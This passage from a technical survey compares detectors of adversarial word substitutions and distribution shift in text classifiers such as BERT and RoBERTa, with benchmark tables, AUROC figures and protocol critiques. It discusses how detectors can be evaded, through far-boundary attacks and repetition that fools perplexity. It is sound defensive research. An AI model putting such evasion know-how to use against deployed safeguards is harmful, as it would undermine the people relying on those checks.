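The other measure, data uncertainty, leaves the classifier alone and masks random words in $N_d = 100$ copies of the text. A quarter of the copies have 10% of their tokens masked, and the rest have 20%, 30% or 40%. The score is the average probability that the originally predicted class $y$ loses to the others:

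$$\text{DU}(x) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\big(1-p_y(x_i)\big).$$

ADDMU puts model uncertainty and data uncertainty on the same scale by finding the share of clean texts that score at least as high as the tested text on each, $q_m$ and $q_d$ respectively. It then adds the logarithms of these shares, which is equivalent to multiplying them, and flags the text if the total is low enough. A text with $q_m = 0.05$ and $q_d = 0.02$ is unusual on both measures, and the product, 0.001, ranks it as more suspicious than either measure would alone.

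This takes at least 110 runs per text. Yin and colleagues mention in an appendix that they also average the model uncertainty over ten masked copies, which brings the total to about 200. ADDMU doesn't need attacked texts for training, but Yin and colleagues used 100 of them per dataset to choose its settings.

ADDMU detects far-boundary examples almost as well as ordinary attacks, and each of its measures also works fairly well alone. On AG News with TextFooler, data uncertainty caught 98.9% of ordinary attacks and 97.2% of far-boundary ones, while model uncertainty caught 82.0% and 90.7%. So the classifier's prediction on an attacked text can remain unstable even when the classifier is confident in it, probably because the wrong prediction still depends on a few substituted words and many of the masked copies lose some of them.

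Masking can also improve a density score. Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's score over masked copies of the text, which raised the share of far-boundary TextFooler attacks detected from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG News and from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp. On SST-2 the gain was only about five percentage points.

The hypothesis therefore needs correcting, because being near the boundary is only one reason the classifier reacts strongly to changes in a text. Detectors that rely on it are easy to evade. UAPAD seems especially easy to evade, since it flags a text only if a disturbance of fixed strength changes the label. That is a guess, because Yin and colleagues did not test WDR, and neither the UAPAD nor the GPS paper reports results on examples far from the boundary. A search found no tests of this family of detectors on large generative models. Yin and colleagues left out text generation because it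 has no settled definition of a successful attack.

### Edits that leave the answer alone

Like FGWS and RTD-Guard, these detectors are unlikely to detect that "proffers" has replaced "offers" if the classifier still labels the review positive, because masking "proffers" barely changes the class scores. GPS could in principle do better because it measures the text's vector, but its BiLSTM was trained only on successful attacks.

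The nearest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' tests with failed attacks, which change the words but not the classifier's answer. Adding these to the successful attacks lowered UAPAD's accuracy in all nine combinations of dataset and attack, by between 2.5 and 8.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues don't say what share of the texts were failed attacks, so UAPAD's detection rate on failed attacks alone is unknown. The rate would probably be even lower for "proffers", because a failed attack has at least searched for words that reduce the classifier's confidence, which brings the text closer to the boundary.

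These detectors can also miss an edit that changes a sentence's real sentiment, so that the classifier is right to change its answer. In one film review, BAE changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen", and ADDMU did not flag the result. Yin and colleagues asked people to label the sentiment of attacked SST-2 sentences. They judged that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the BAE attacks that ADDMU missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. A sentence that has really become negative can lie well inside the classifier's negative region, where its prediction has no reason to be unstable. A company that wants to discard every altered review would still count such a sentence as a miss.

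## Testing detectors on both kinds of shift

Almost all the tests described so far measured how well a detector finds adversarial substitutions. Researchers who study sentence-level shift mostly use other detectors and other data. This leaves unclear whether a detector built to find texts from another domain would also catch replaced words. It is also unclear whether FGWS or RTD-Guard, installed on a film-review classifier, would flag ordinary news items as tampered with.

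### Semantic and background shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, explain why the same detector can catch one shifted text and miss another. They split a text's representation $\phi(x)$ into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\, \phi_b(x)], \qquad p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s).$$

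For a sentiment classifier, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background one. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" while the words of praise stay much the same. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because none of the training classes covers it. Real shifts often mix the two, so Arora and colleagues classify each shift by the kind that dominates.

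The split predicts how confidence and density should behave. If semantic and background features are independent within each class, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y).$$

An ideal classifier's prediction does not depend on the background features, so it would be equally confident about a film review and a book review with the same words of praise. The density $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$ depends on both kinds of feature. In a simulation with 200 features, the best possible classifier's confidence never detected background shifts better than chance, however large they were, while density detected the large ones. Confidence did better on semantic shifts.

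The simulation also gives an idea of how little a single word affects a text's distance from its class centre. Every feature has a variance of 1, so the squared distance averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. Moving 160 background features by one unit each adds 160, or eight standard deviations, while moving just one of them adds 1, too little for any threshold to detect. That feature would have to move about 4.5 units to add one standard deviation.

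### Confidence and perplexity on real texts

Arora and colleagues then compared maximum probability from a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier with GPT-2 perplexity. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the classifier's training texts, so that perplexity would measure how unusual a text was relative to those texts rather than to English in general. The table gives AUROCs for the news, encyclopedia and review datasets.

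| Training texts | Shifted texts | Shift | Maximum probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost news, five largest classes | The other 36 classes | Semantic | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia extracts, four classes | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | Background | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | Background | 0.83 | 0.97 |
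| IMDb | Yelp | Background | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Background | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Yelp | IMDb | Background | 0.62 | 0.87 |

Perplexity did better than confidence on five of the six other background shifts, which were between collections of sentence pairs like MultiNLI. The claim that confidence is better on semantic shifts rests on only two pairs of datasets here.

Confidence sometimes detects a shift poorly because the classifier still works well on the new text. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% on SST-2 itself, so lower confidence on Yelp would not have been justified. This is not a problem for a user who only wants a warning of likely errors, but confidence gives almost no information to a user who needs to know that the text came from elsewhere.

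Arora and colleagues also varied the size of a background shift. They appended 25 to 200 words of Wikipedia text to clean SST-2 sentences, and the same amount of text from online comments to the shifted ones. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the additions grew. But even 25 words is longer than the median SST-2 sentence, so the experiment did not test shifts nearly as small as a word-level perturbation.

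### When only a few words change

Replacing "offers" with "proffers" changes a background feature. On this account, maximum probability should not respond to the change, and perplexity should respond too weakly to be useful in a long review. Replacing "funny" with "dull" changes a semantic feature, but the classifier has learned both words equally well. It can confidently give the new, correct label, and nothing about the text looks abnormal.

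The closest test uses IMDb reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. Maximum probability distinguished the edited reviews from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.64, and perplexity did so with 0.54. A simple classifier trained on examples of both still reached only 0.78. Arora and colleagues count these edits as a semantic shift, though they introduce no new class, since the edited reviews are still either favourable or unfavourable. The lack of a new class probably explains why maximum probability helped so little. The edits could go beyond replacing words, so the figures are only a guide to how well these methods would detect a swapped opinion word.

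Adversarial substitutions don't fit either category well. Arora and colleagues define the features by the true relation between texts and labels, so a good synonym, which keeps the correct label the same, changes only the background. But the synonym still raises the victim classifier's probability for another label. The formula assumes an ideal classifier, and the victim isn't one, so maximum probability can catch many attacks that the theory would class as background shifts.

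Two further tests provide little evidence about replaced words. In one, a single word in a sentence pair has a random spelling error, and the AUROC was 0.58 for maximum probability and 0.44 for perplexity. A misspelling should make a text slightly more surprising, so an AUROC below 0.5 for perplexity suggests that the altered pairs also differ from the clean ones in some other way.

The other test uses pairs whose two sentences are nearly identical except for an antonym. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.045, so it almost always ranked the altered pairs as more normal than clean ones. GPT-2 gives high probability to repeated wording, which outweighs any drop in probability from the antonym. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity detector.

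### Eight detectors and scrambled headlines

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared eight detectors that need neither retraining nor examples of shifted texts. All of them work with a finished RoBERTa classifier. Several modify the maximum-probability idea. The energy score, for instance, uses the classifier's raw class scores $z_k$:

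$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(z_k).$$

If a classifier gives one text class scores of 6 and 0 and another text scores of 3 and −3, it is 99.8% confident about both. Their energies are −6.0 and −3.0, so the second text is more abnormal by the energy score. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score, and GradNorm uses the size of the gradients at the classification layer. KL-Matching compares the output probabilities with the typical pattern for each class, and DICE discards some of the network's weights. The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, measures the distance from a text's vector to those of training texts. ViM combines a text's vector with its class scores.

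For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. They trained a classifier on one of three topics (computers, politics or sports) and tested it on the other two. For background shift, they used IMDb, SST-2 and Yelp. The first two columns of figures are averages over six pairs of datasets, and the last column covers scrambled headlines.

| Detector | Semantic shift | Background shift | Scrambled headlines |
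|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| ViM | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Maximum probability | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| ReAct | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GradNorm | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| KL-Matching | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DICE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Every detector did worse on background shift. Energy, ReAct and GradNorm outperformed maximum probability only where the class was new, as Arora and colleagues' account predicts for methods based on the class scores.

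The two studies report different results for maximum probability. Both used the base version of RoBERTa on the same six pairs of review datasets, but Baran and colleagues' AUROCs are 0.03 to 0.18 higher on every pair. They trained their classifiers for longer and averaged results over five training runs, and either difference could contribute to the gap. A gap of a few hundredths between detectors from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

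The scrambled headlines are the part of the benchmark most relevant to replaced words. Baran and colleagues pooled the words of all the HuffPost headlines in a category and redistributed them at random, keeping only the length of each headline. Each scrambled headline mixes words from many originals, although the paper describes the texts as having shuffled word order. This method preserves the category's word frequencies but removes the context.

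The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on the resulting text, which any reader would recognize as nonsense. Six of the eight detectors scored above 0.95 on foreign-language texts. Baran and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned language models still behave rather like bag-of-words models when they classify text.

They did not replace single words, but a detector that misses a headline in which hardly any word fits its neighbours is unlikely to flag "way" in place of "best" in an otherwise normal sentence. An adversarial substitution could still trigger it, because the attacker chose the word for its effect on the class scores. Longer texts might also give a better result, since headlines of about ten words offer little context. The benchmark leaves out perplexity, which depends on word order and would presumably have done much better on the scrambled texts.

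### What fine-tuning removes

A classifier's insensitivity to style and word order may come partly from its training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, applied the same detectors to RoBERTa's vectors before and after fine-tuning. Their four non-semantic shifts, the equivalent of background shifts, were between SST-2 and IMDb and between two collections of toxic comments. Their four semantic shifts held back some classes of news items or of user requests. These are the average AUROCs:

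| Detector | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, before fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance, after fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| KNN, before fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| KNN, after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Maximum probability | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning made new classes easier to detect but new styles much harder to detect. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean texts, the Mahalanobis detector missed 30% of the non-semantic shifts before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. Chen and colleagues' average of 0.73 for KNN is far below Baran and colleagues' 0.92 on background shifts. The choice of datasets may explain much of the difference, since Chen and colleagues' average includes the toxic comments and leaves out Yelp.

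To find out what was lost, they saved copies of RoBERTa at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2. For each copy they trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict properties of a sentence from its vector. One probe predicted the sentence's length and another predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and so did detection of IMDb reviews. The length probe is relevant because length is the main difference between SST-2 and IMDb.

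A parallel decline doesn't prove causation, so they also tried training methods that preserve more of the original model. The most effective method trained only the classification layer first, then the whole network. It reduced the share of missed non-semantic shifts from 81% to 60% but raised the share of missed semantic shifts from 34% to 42%. The result supports their explanation, though most of the damage remained.

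Their remedy, GNOME, uses both versions of the model. It computes a Mahalanobis distance from the pre-trained vectors and another from the fine-tuned ones, puts them on a common scale and averages them:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right].$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from clean validation texts. Across the eight pairs, GNOME's miss rate on shifted texts was 8.1 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method. The drawback of averaging is that a text two standard deviations from the mean in one version and typical in the other scores only 1.

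Chen and colleagues did not test replaced words. Their closest test is the probe for swapped neighbouring words, and its drop in performance is consistent with Baran and colleagues' results on scrambled headlines. Fine-tuning seems to weaken information about whether words are in a sensible order, and it might also weaken information about whether a synonym fits. It does not hide all adversarial substitutions, since RDE detects many of them from fine-tuned vectors.

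### Synonyms and antonyms in a network of texts

*Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents TextTopoOOD, a test framework that is unusual in including both word replacement and changes of topic and domain. It covers eleven networks of texts, such as papers that cite one another or products that people buy together. Some tests hold back whole classes that are similar or dissimilar to the rest, and one separates older papers from newer ones. Others rewire the links or move texts to the wrong place in the network.

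The word test replaces words with synonyms or antonyms from WordNet. In one of the paper's examples, "Recent advances" becomes "Ancient advances" and "more efficient" becomes "more inefficient". In principle, comparing synonyms with antonyms could show whether a detector responds to a change of meaning or only to unfamiliar words. Most of the labels are topics or product categories, though, so an antonym seldom changes the correct label. For example, replacing "recent" with "ancient" in a paper about language processing doesn't change its topic.

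These settings don't isolate how well detectors recognize word substitutions. Academic texts often lack suitable substitutes, so the experiments replace every eligible word for which WordNet has an alternative. They then insert, delete, change or swap a letter in every replaced word, so a detector could score well by spotting the misspellings alone. The main results also average each detector's scores over all the scenarios. The energy score's average AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.87 across the eleven networks, but these averages combine results for altered words, rewired links and new topics. The appendix gives separate scores for altered words, but they come from the same misspelt texts.

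The network adds another complication. Some of the detectors average each text's score with those of its neighbours:

$$e^{(k)} = \alpha\, e^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, D^{-1}A\, e^{(k-1)},$$

where $e^{(k)}$ holds the scores after $k$ rounds, $A$ records the links, $D$ the number of links each text has, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the word test, the neighbours are altered as well, so averaging can reinforce the signal. A real attacker might change one text among many clean ones. A single round of averaging would then halve the difference between that text's score and its neighbours' normal ones.

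The paper also tested two large language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as detectors, but only for new classes. On Cora, a network of computer-science papers, GPT-4o mini had a false positive rate of 34.9%, compared with 25.3% for the paper's own detector at the same true positive rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-4o mini but worse than the paper's detector. Newer models have since replaced both, and the experiment did not measure how well either finds a replaced word.

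### Keeping the separate tokens

Most of these detectors reduce each text to one vector before scoring it, which can hide a few odd tokens. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give an extreme artificial example in *AP-OOD*. Each normal text has one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while each abnormal text has one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds average to roughly $(0,0)$, so no detector that uses only the average can tell them apart.

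AP-OOD replaces the plain average of the token vectors $z_i$ with a weighted one:

$$\bar{z} = \sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, w \cdot z_j)}.$$

The vector $w$ is a learned direction, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours tokens that point in that direction. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally. In the example, with $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the normal text's tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$ and get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so $w \cdot \bar{z}$ is about 1.93. The abnormal text's tokens both have a dot product of 0 with $w$, so their average does too.

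The detector computes the same weighted average over all the training texts to get a reference point $\mu$. It then adds up the squared differences $(w \cdot \bar{z} - w \cdot \mu)^2$ over many directions $w$. It learns these directions from normal texts by making the differences small, with a penalty that stops $w$ from shrinking to zero. Examples of abnormal texts are optional but improve the detector further.

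In principle, this weighting could help detect replaced words. If one token in a 161-token review has a product of 10 with $w$ and the rest have 0, it gets over 99% of the weight when $\beta = 1$, compared with 0.6% in a plain average. But a replaced word that points away from every learned direction would get even less weight than in a plain average. AP-OOD learns its directions from normal texts alone, so they may not pick out odd synonyms.

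Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on generative models, which have no class probabilities to use. One was PEGASUS, a summariser fine-tuned on BBC news. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs, a Mahalanobis detector with plain averaging missed 92% of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, while AP-OOD missed 13%. Both detectors were almost perfect on casual dialogues, so AP-OOD's pooling helps mainly when the shifted text resembles the training data.

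English-to-French translation was much harder. AP-OOD's average AUROC was 0.75 on the model's input vectors and 0.77 on its output vectors, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the best older vector-based method. Even the better version missed 70% of the shifted texts. These main experiments use whole texts from other sources, such as law, medicine and film subtitles, and do not replace individual words. Hofmann and colleagues also tried a general language model with 160 million parameters. They leave large language models to future work, partly because such models train on so much text that it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution.

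### Mistaking a new topic for tampering

There is less evidence on the reverse question. As with RDE, users can't tell from an alarm based on maximum probability whether the text is an attacked review or a news item.

Many ordinary newspaper words, such as "inflation", are probably rare in film reviews, so FGWS would try to replace them. A news item contains no clear opinion to keep the prediction stable, so the replacements could easily set off a false alarm.

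RTD-Guard masks five tokens even if none of them looks suspicious. In "Central bank holds rates as inflation cools", that would be most of the headline, and the prediction could easily change. A change would be less likely in longer news items. WDR and GPS have no examples of new topics in their training data.

The test would simply involve giving Yelp reviews or news items to a film-review classifier and counting how many a replaced-word detector flags. None of the five studies of shift above does this, and the published tests of FGWS and RTD-Guard compare attacked texts with clean ones from the same source.

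In the table below, "measured" means a study has tested the combination. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from how the detector works or from a related test, and "untested" means none of these studies covers it. The percentages for clean texts are false-alarm rates, which depend largely on the threshold.

| Detector family | Clean text | Harmless rare-word replacement | Adversarial substitution | Sentence-level shift |
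|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Measured: 5% by choice of threshold | Inferred: missed | Measured: good on TextFooler, weaker on strict or confident attacks | Measured: good on new classes, erratic on new styles |
| Energy score | Measured: 5% by choice of threshold | Inferred: missed | Untested | Measured: good on new classes, weaker on new styles |
| Perplexity of the whole text | Measured: 10% by choice of threshold | Inferred: mostly missed in long texts | Measured: AUROC from 0.63 to 0.91 | Measured, with GPT-2 fine-tuned: good on new styles, weak on new classes |
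| Feature density or distance, last fine-tuned layer | Measured: 10% by choice of threshold | Inferred: missed | Measured: good on long texts, weaker on short ones and confident attacks | Measured: good on new classes, mixed on new styles; untested for RDE |
| Feature distance, early layer or before fine-tuning | Measured: 5% by choice of threshold | Inferred: missed in early layers; untested before fine-tuning | Measured in early layers: mostly missed; untested before fine-tuning | Measured: good on new styles; weaker on new classes before fine-tuning |
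| Word frequency (FGWS) | Measured: 9% to 11% | Inferred: missed, because confidence hardly moves | Measured: good on WordNet synonyms, poor on BAE | Untested; false alarms likely |
| Fit to context (DISP, RTD-Guard) | Measured: 9% to 12% for DISP | Inferred: DISP may flag it, RTD-Guard would miss it | Measured: RTD-Guard good on long texts, DISP weaker | Untested; false alarms likely on short texts |
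| Reaction to a second edit (WDR, GPS, ADDMU) | Measured: at least 40% for WDR in one test on short reviews | Inferred: mostly missed | Measured: good on long texts, weaker on short ones | Untested |
| Weighted token pooling (AP-OOD) | Measured: 5% by choice of threshold | Untested | Untested | Measured: good in summarisation, weak in translation |

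## How test design changes the scores

Many scores for detecting replaced words come from one benchmark of attacked texts, which Yoo and colleagues published in 2022. A detector's score on it depends partly on which clean texts the tester uses, how many there are, and whether failed attacks count.

### The benchmark and its two protocols

The benchmark covers four datasets (IMDb, AG News, SST-2 and Yelp), four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj) and four victim models (BERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network). Yoo and colleagues generated the attacks in advance because some are slow. TF-adj, for example, took up to 44 hours for 5,000 IMDb reviews. Testing every detector on the same pre-generated texts makes comparisons fairer, but the attacks can't adapt to the detector being tested.

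For their own experiments they used only BERT and RoBERTa, and left out TF-adj on SST-2 because it produced too few successful attacks. They describe two ways to build a test:

1. Draw two separate sets of texts. Attack one set and keep the successful attacks, then use the other set as the clean texts.
2. Draw one set. Attack it and keep the successful attacks, then use the same set, unedited, as the clean texts.

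A tester who uses separate sets can choose the proportion of attacked texts, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for about half. In a single set, the attack's success rate determines the proportion. The table shows how this affects the scores of RDE, their density detector, when the attacks target BERT.

| Dataset and attack | Protocol | TPR at 10% FPR | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, TextFooler | Separate sets | 96.6% | 93.5% | 0.977 |
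| IMDb, TextFooler | Same set | 96.8% | 93.2% | 0.977 |
| IMDb, TF-adj | Separate sets | 98.8% | 95.0% | 0.987 |
| IMDb, TF-adj | Same set | 98.8% | 73.7% | 0.986 |
| AG News, BAE | Separate sets | 96.6% | 93.7% | 0.969 |
| AG News, BAE | Same set | 94.0% | 69.9% | 0.962 |
| AG News, TF-adj | Separate sets | 98.2% | 95.4% | 0.975 |
| AG News, TF-adj | Same set | 96.6% | 47.4% | 0.966 |

TF-adj makes BERT misclassify only about 5% of AG News items, so the single-set test has roughly 21 clean texts for every attacked one. False alarms outnumber correct detections and F1 halves, although the detector is nearly as good as before. An F1 score from one protocol is therefore a poor guide to the score from the other.

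Using each text twice, once clean and once attacked, has little effect on AUROC. AUROC compares every attacked text with every clean one, so an attacked text's own original is only one of many comparisons. The main benefit is that the two groups start out similar in topic and length.

The single-set protocol also keeps clean texts that the classifier gets wrong. A detector may flag these texts, so including them makes the test more realistic. Yoo and colleagues tuned the frequency threshold of FGWS on held-out examples of each attack, which favours FGWS because a real defender may not know which attack to expect.

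### Failed attacks

Most tests discard attacks that fail to change the classifier's answer. The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate, because AUROC is a chance over random pairs of texts. If a share $s$ of the attacks succeed, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = s\,A_{\text{success}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{fail}},$$

where $A_{\text{success}}$ and $A_{\text{fail}}$ are the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks separately.

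BAE succeeds on 14% of AG News items. Suppose RDE cannot distinguish BAE's failed attempts from clean texts, so that $A_{\text{fail}} = 0.5$. Including these attempts in the test would then lower RDE's AUROC from 0.969 to 0.14 × 0.969 + 0.86 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57, which is barely better than guessing. TextFooler succeeds on 99% of IMDb items, so the AUROC there would hardly change.

When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks in the test, the AUROC changed little for TextFooler and PWWS but dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj. They warn against reading too much into the drop because some failed attempts are almost identical to the original text, so a low detection rate in this test doesn't show that an attack is subtle.

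Excluding failed attacks from the test is reasonable if the detector only has to prevent wrong answers. But it greatly overstates the detector's performance for a company that wants to discard every review someone has tampered with.

### Seven detectors on the same attacks

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran seven detectors on the benchmark's attacks against BERT, leaving out SST-2. These are the AUROCs, with "Gaussian" standing for the plain density score without RDE's corrections:

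| Dataset and attack | Perplexity | FGWS | Gaussian | RDE | GradMask | WDR | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 0.886 | 0.842 | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| AG News, PWWS | 0.869 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| AG News, BAE | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.912 | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| AG News, TF-adj | 0.659 | 0.729 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
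| IMDb, TextFooler | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.944 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.983 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 0.695 | 0.908 | 0.923 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| IMDb, BAE | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| IMDb, TF-adj | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.968 | 0.965 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.651 | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| Yelp, PWWS | 0.748 | 0.910 | 0.663 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
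| Yelp, BAE | 0.665 | 0.703 | 0.663 | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.983 |
| Yelp, TF-adj | 0.627 | 0.823 | 0.660 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.989 |

RTD-Guard leads in 11 of the 12 cases and comes third in the other, TF-adj on IMDb. Its average AUROC is 0.981, compared with 0.965 for WDR, 0.961 for GradMask and 0.958 for RDE. Even matching the other methods would have been a good result, because RTD-Guard needs neither attacked texts nor access to the classifier's internals.

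The choice of attack matters most for the two simplest detectors, FGWS and perplexity. FGWS scores about 0.91 against PWWS on every dataset but only 0.70 to 0.72 against BAE. Perplexity is weaker on long reviews than on short news items, but only against TextFooler and PWWS. Against BAE it scores about 0.66 on every dataset, so text length can't be the limiting factor there.

Small gaps in this table don't mean much. Zhu and colleagues report lower AUROCs for RDE than Yoo and colleagues do in ten of the twelve cases and slightly higher ones in the other two. All eight of their RDE figures for AG News and IMDb are closer to Yoo and colleagues' results without MCD, the step that removes outliers, than to those for the full method. Zhu and colleagues may have left that step out, though they don't say so. RTD-Guard would still score higher than the original RDE figures in ten cases, the same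 in one and lower in one.

Zhu and colleagues list BERT's accuracy on IMDb as 99.0%, whereas the benchmark gives 91.9%, and they don't explain the difference. If 99.0% is the accuracy on the clean reviews they used, those reviews included almost none that BERT misclassifies, so detection was easier for every method that relies on confidence. They also report F1 scores up to 97.1%, but F1 can't exceed 95.2% at a 10% false positive rate with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, so some of those scores must come from a different threshold or mix of texts.

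### Running times

Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on 2,444 AG News texts with one graphics card. BERT alone took 8.9 seconds.

| Detector | Total time | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 14 ms |
| Gaussian | 40.6 s | 17 ms |
| RDE | 63.9 s | 26 ms |
| FGWS | 78.3 s | 32 ms |
| Perplexity | 123.1 s | 50 ms |
| GradMask | 168.3 s | 69 ms |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 157 ms |

RTD-Guard takes four times as long as the classifier alone, though its time has been described as only marginally longer. It is still the fastest of the seven methods. WDR takes about as long as 43 runs of BERT, as expected, because it removes each word in turn from texts with a median length of 44 words.

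GradMask's running time is harder to explain because it equals that of 19 BERT runs, although the method needs only a couple of runs and one pass to compute gradients. The code Zhu and colleagues used may account for part of that time, so better implementations could change the ranking of the slower detectors.

### One classifier per dataset

Zhu and colleagues used a single fine-tuned BERT for each dataset, which is a narrow basis for a ranking. The Gaussian score, for instance, does badly on Yelp with BERT but well with RoBERTa.

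*RedHerring Attack* (2025) tested three of the detectors from earlier sections on PWWS attacks against three or four victim models per dataset. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. ALBERT is a compact variant of BERT.

| Dataset | Victim | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | ALBERT | 94.0% | 89.8% | 94.1% |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 92.3% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
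| AG News | DistilBERT | 93.3% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| IMDb | ALBERT | 84.9% | 85.4% | 70.0% |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 88.2% | 90.5% | 77.0% |
| IMDb | DistilBERT | 80.3% | 82.2% | 73.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | ALBERT | 55.5% | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 77.1% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 60.2% | 82.6% | 78.8% |

On the same short film reviews, WDR is 77% accurate with RoBERTa and close to guessing with ALBERT. The ranking of detectors also changes. WDR beats FGWS against PWWS on all three of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, but here it loses to FGWS on IMDb with every victim model. The studies also differ in how they trained WDR and which measure they report, so the reversal has several possible causes. Still, it suggests that a lead of one or two hundredths on one BERT model may not carry over to another classifier.

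### When attacked texts are rare

All these tests contain far more attacked texts than most services are likely to receive. If a share $\pi$ of incoming texts is perturbed, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

RTD-Guard catches 98.5% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDb at a 10% false positive rate. If 1% of a site's 10,000 reviews were perturbed, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 perturbed reviews but also flag 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of clean and perturbed reviews, about 91% of its flags would be correct.

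Lowering the false positive rate (FPR) raises the share of flags that are correct much more than catching more attacks does. With the FPR unchanged, a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still be right in only 9.2% of its flags, because nearly all the flags come from clean reviews. The anomaly detector that Wang and colleagues trained on TextFooler caught only 83.6% of attacks on IMDb, but its FPR was 2.6%. On the same 10,000 reviews, it would raise about 341 flags, and about a quarter of them would be correct.

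Although the usual 10% FPR is convenient for comparing detectors, it is therefore a poor setting for deploying them. Yoo and colleagues say that the threshold should depend on the application and that the standard should become stricter. The 1% in the example is an assumption, and the detector studies don't measure how common attacked texts are in practice.

The share of unedited texts that a detector flags may also differ from 10%. The results in *RedHerring Attack* can be used to calculate this share for each detector. The ranges cover three victim models per dataset.

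| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 11–15% | 12–20% | 10–15% |
| IMDb | 9–20% | 8–14% | 13–31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 23–45% | 9–24% | 17–31% |
| SST-2 | 26–43% | 9–51% | 16–43% |

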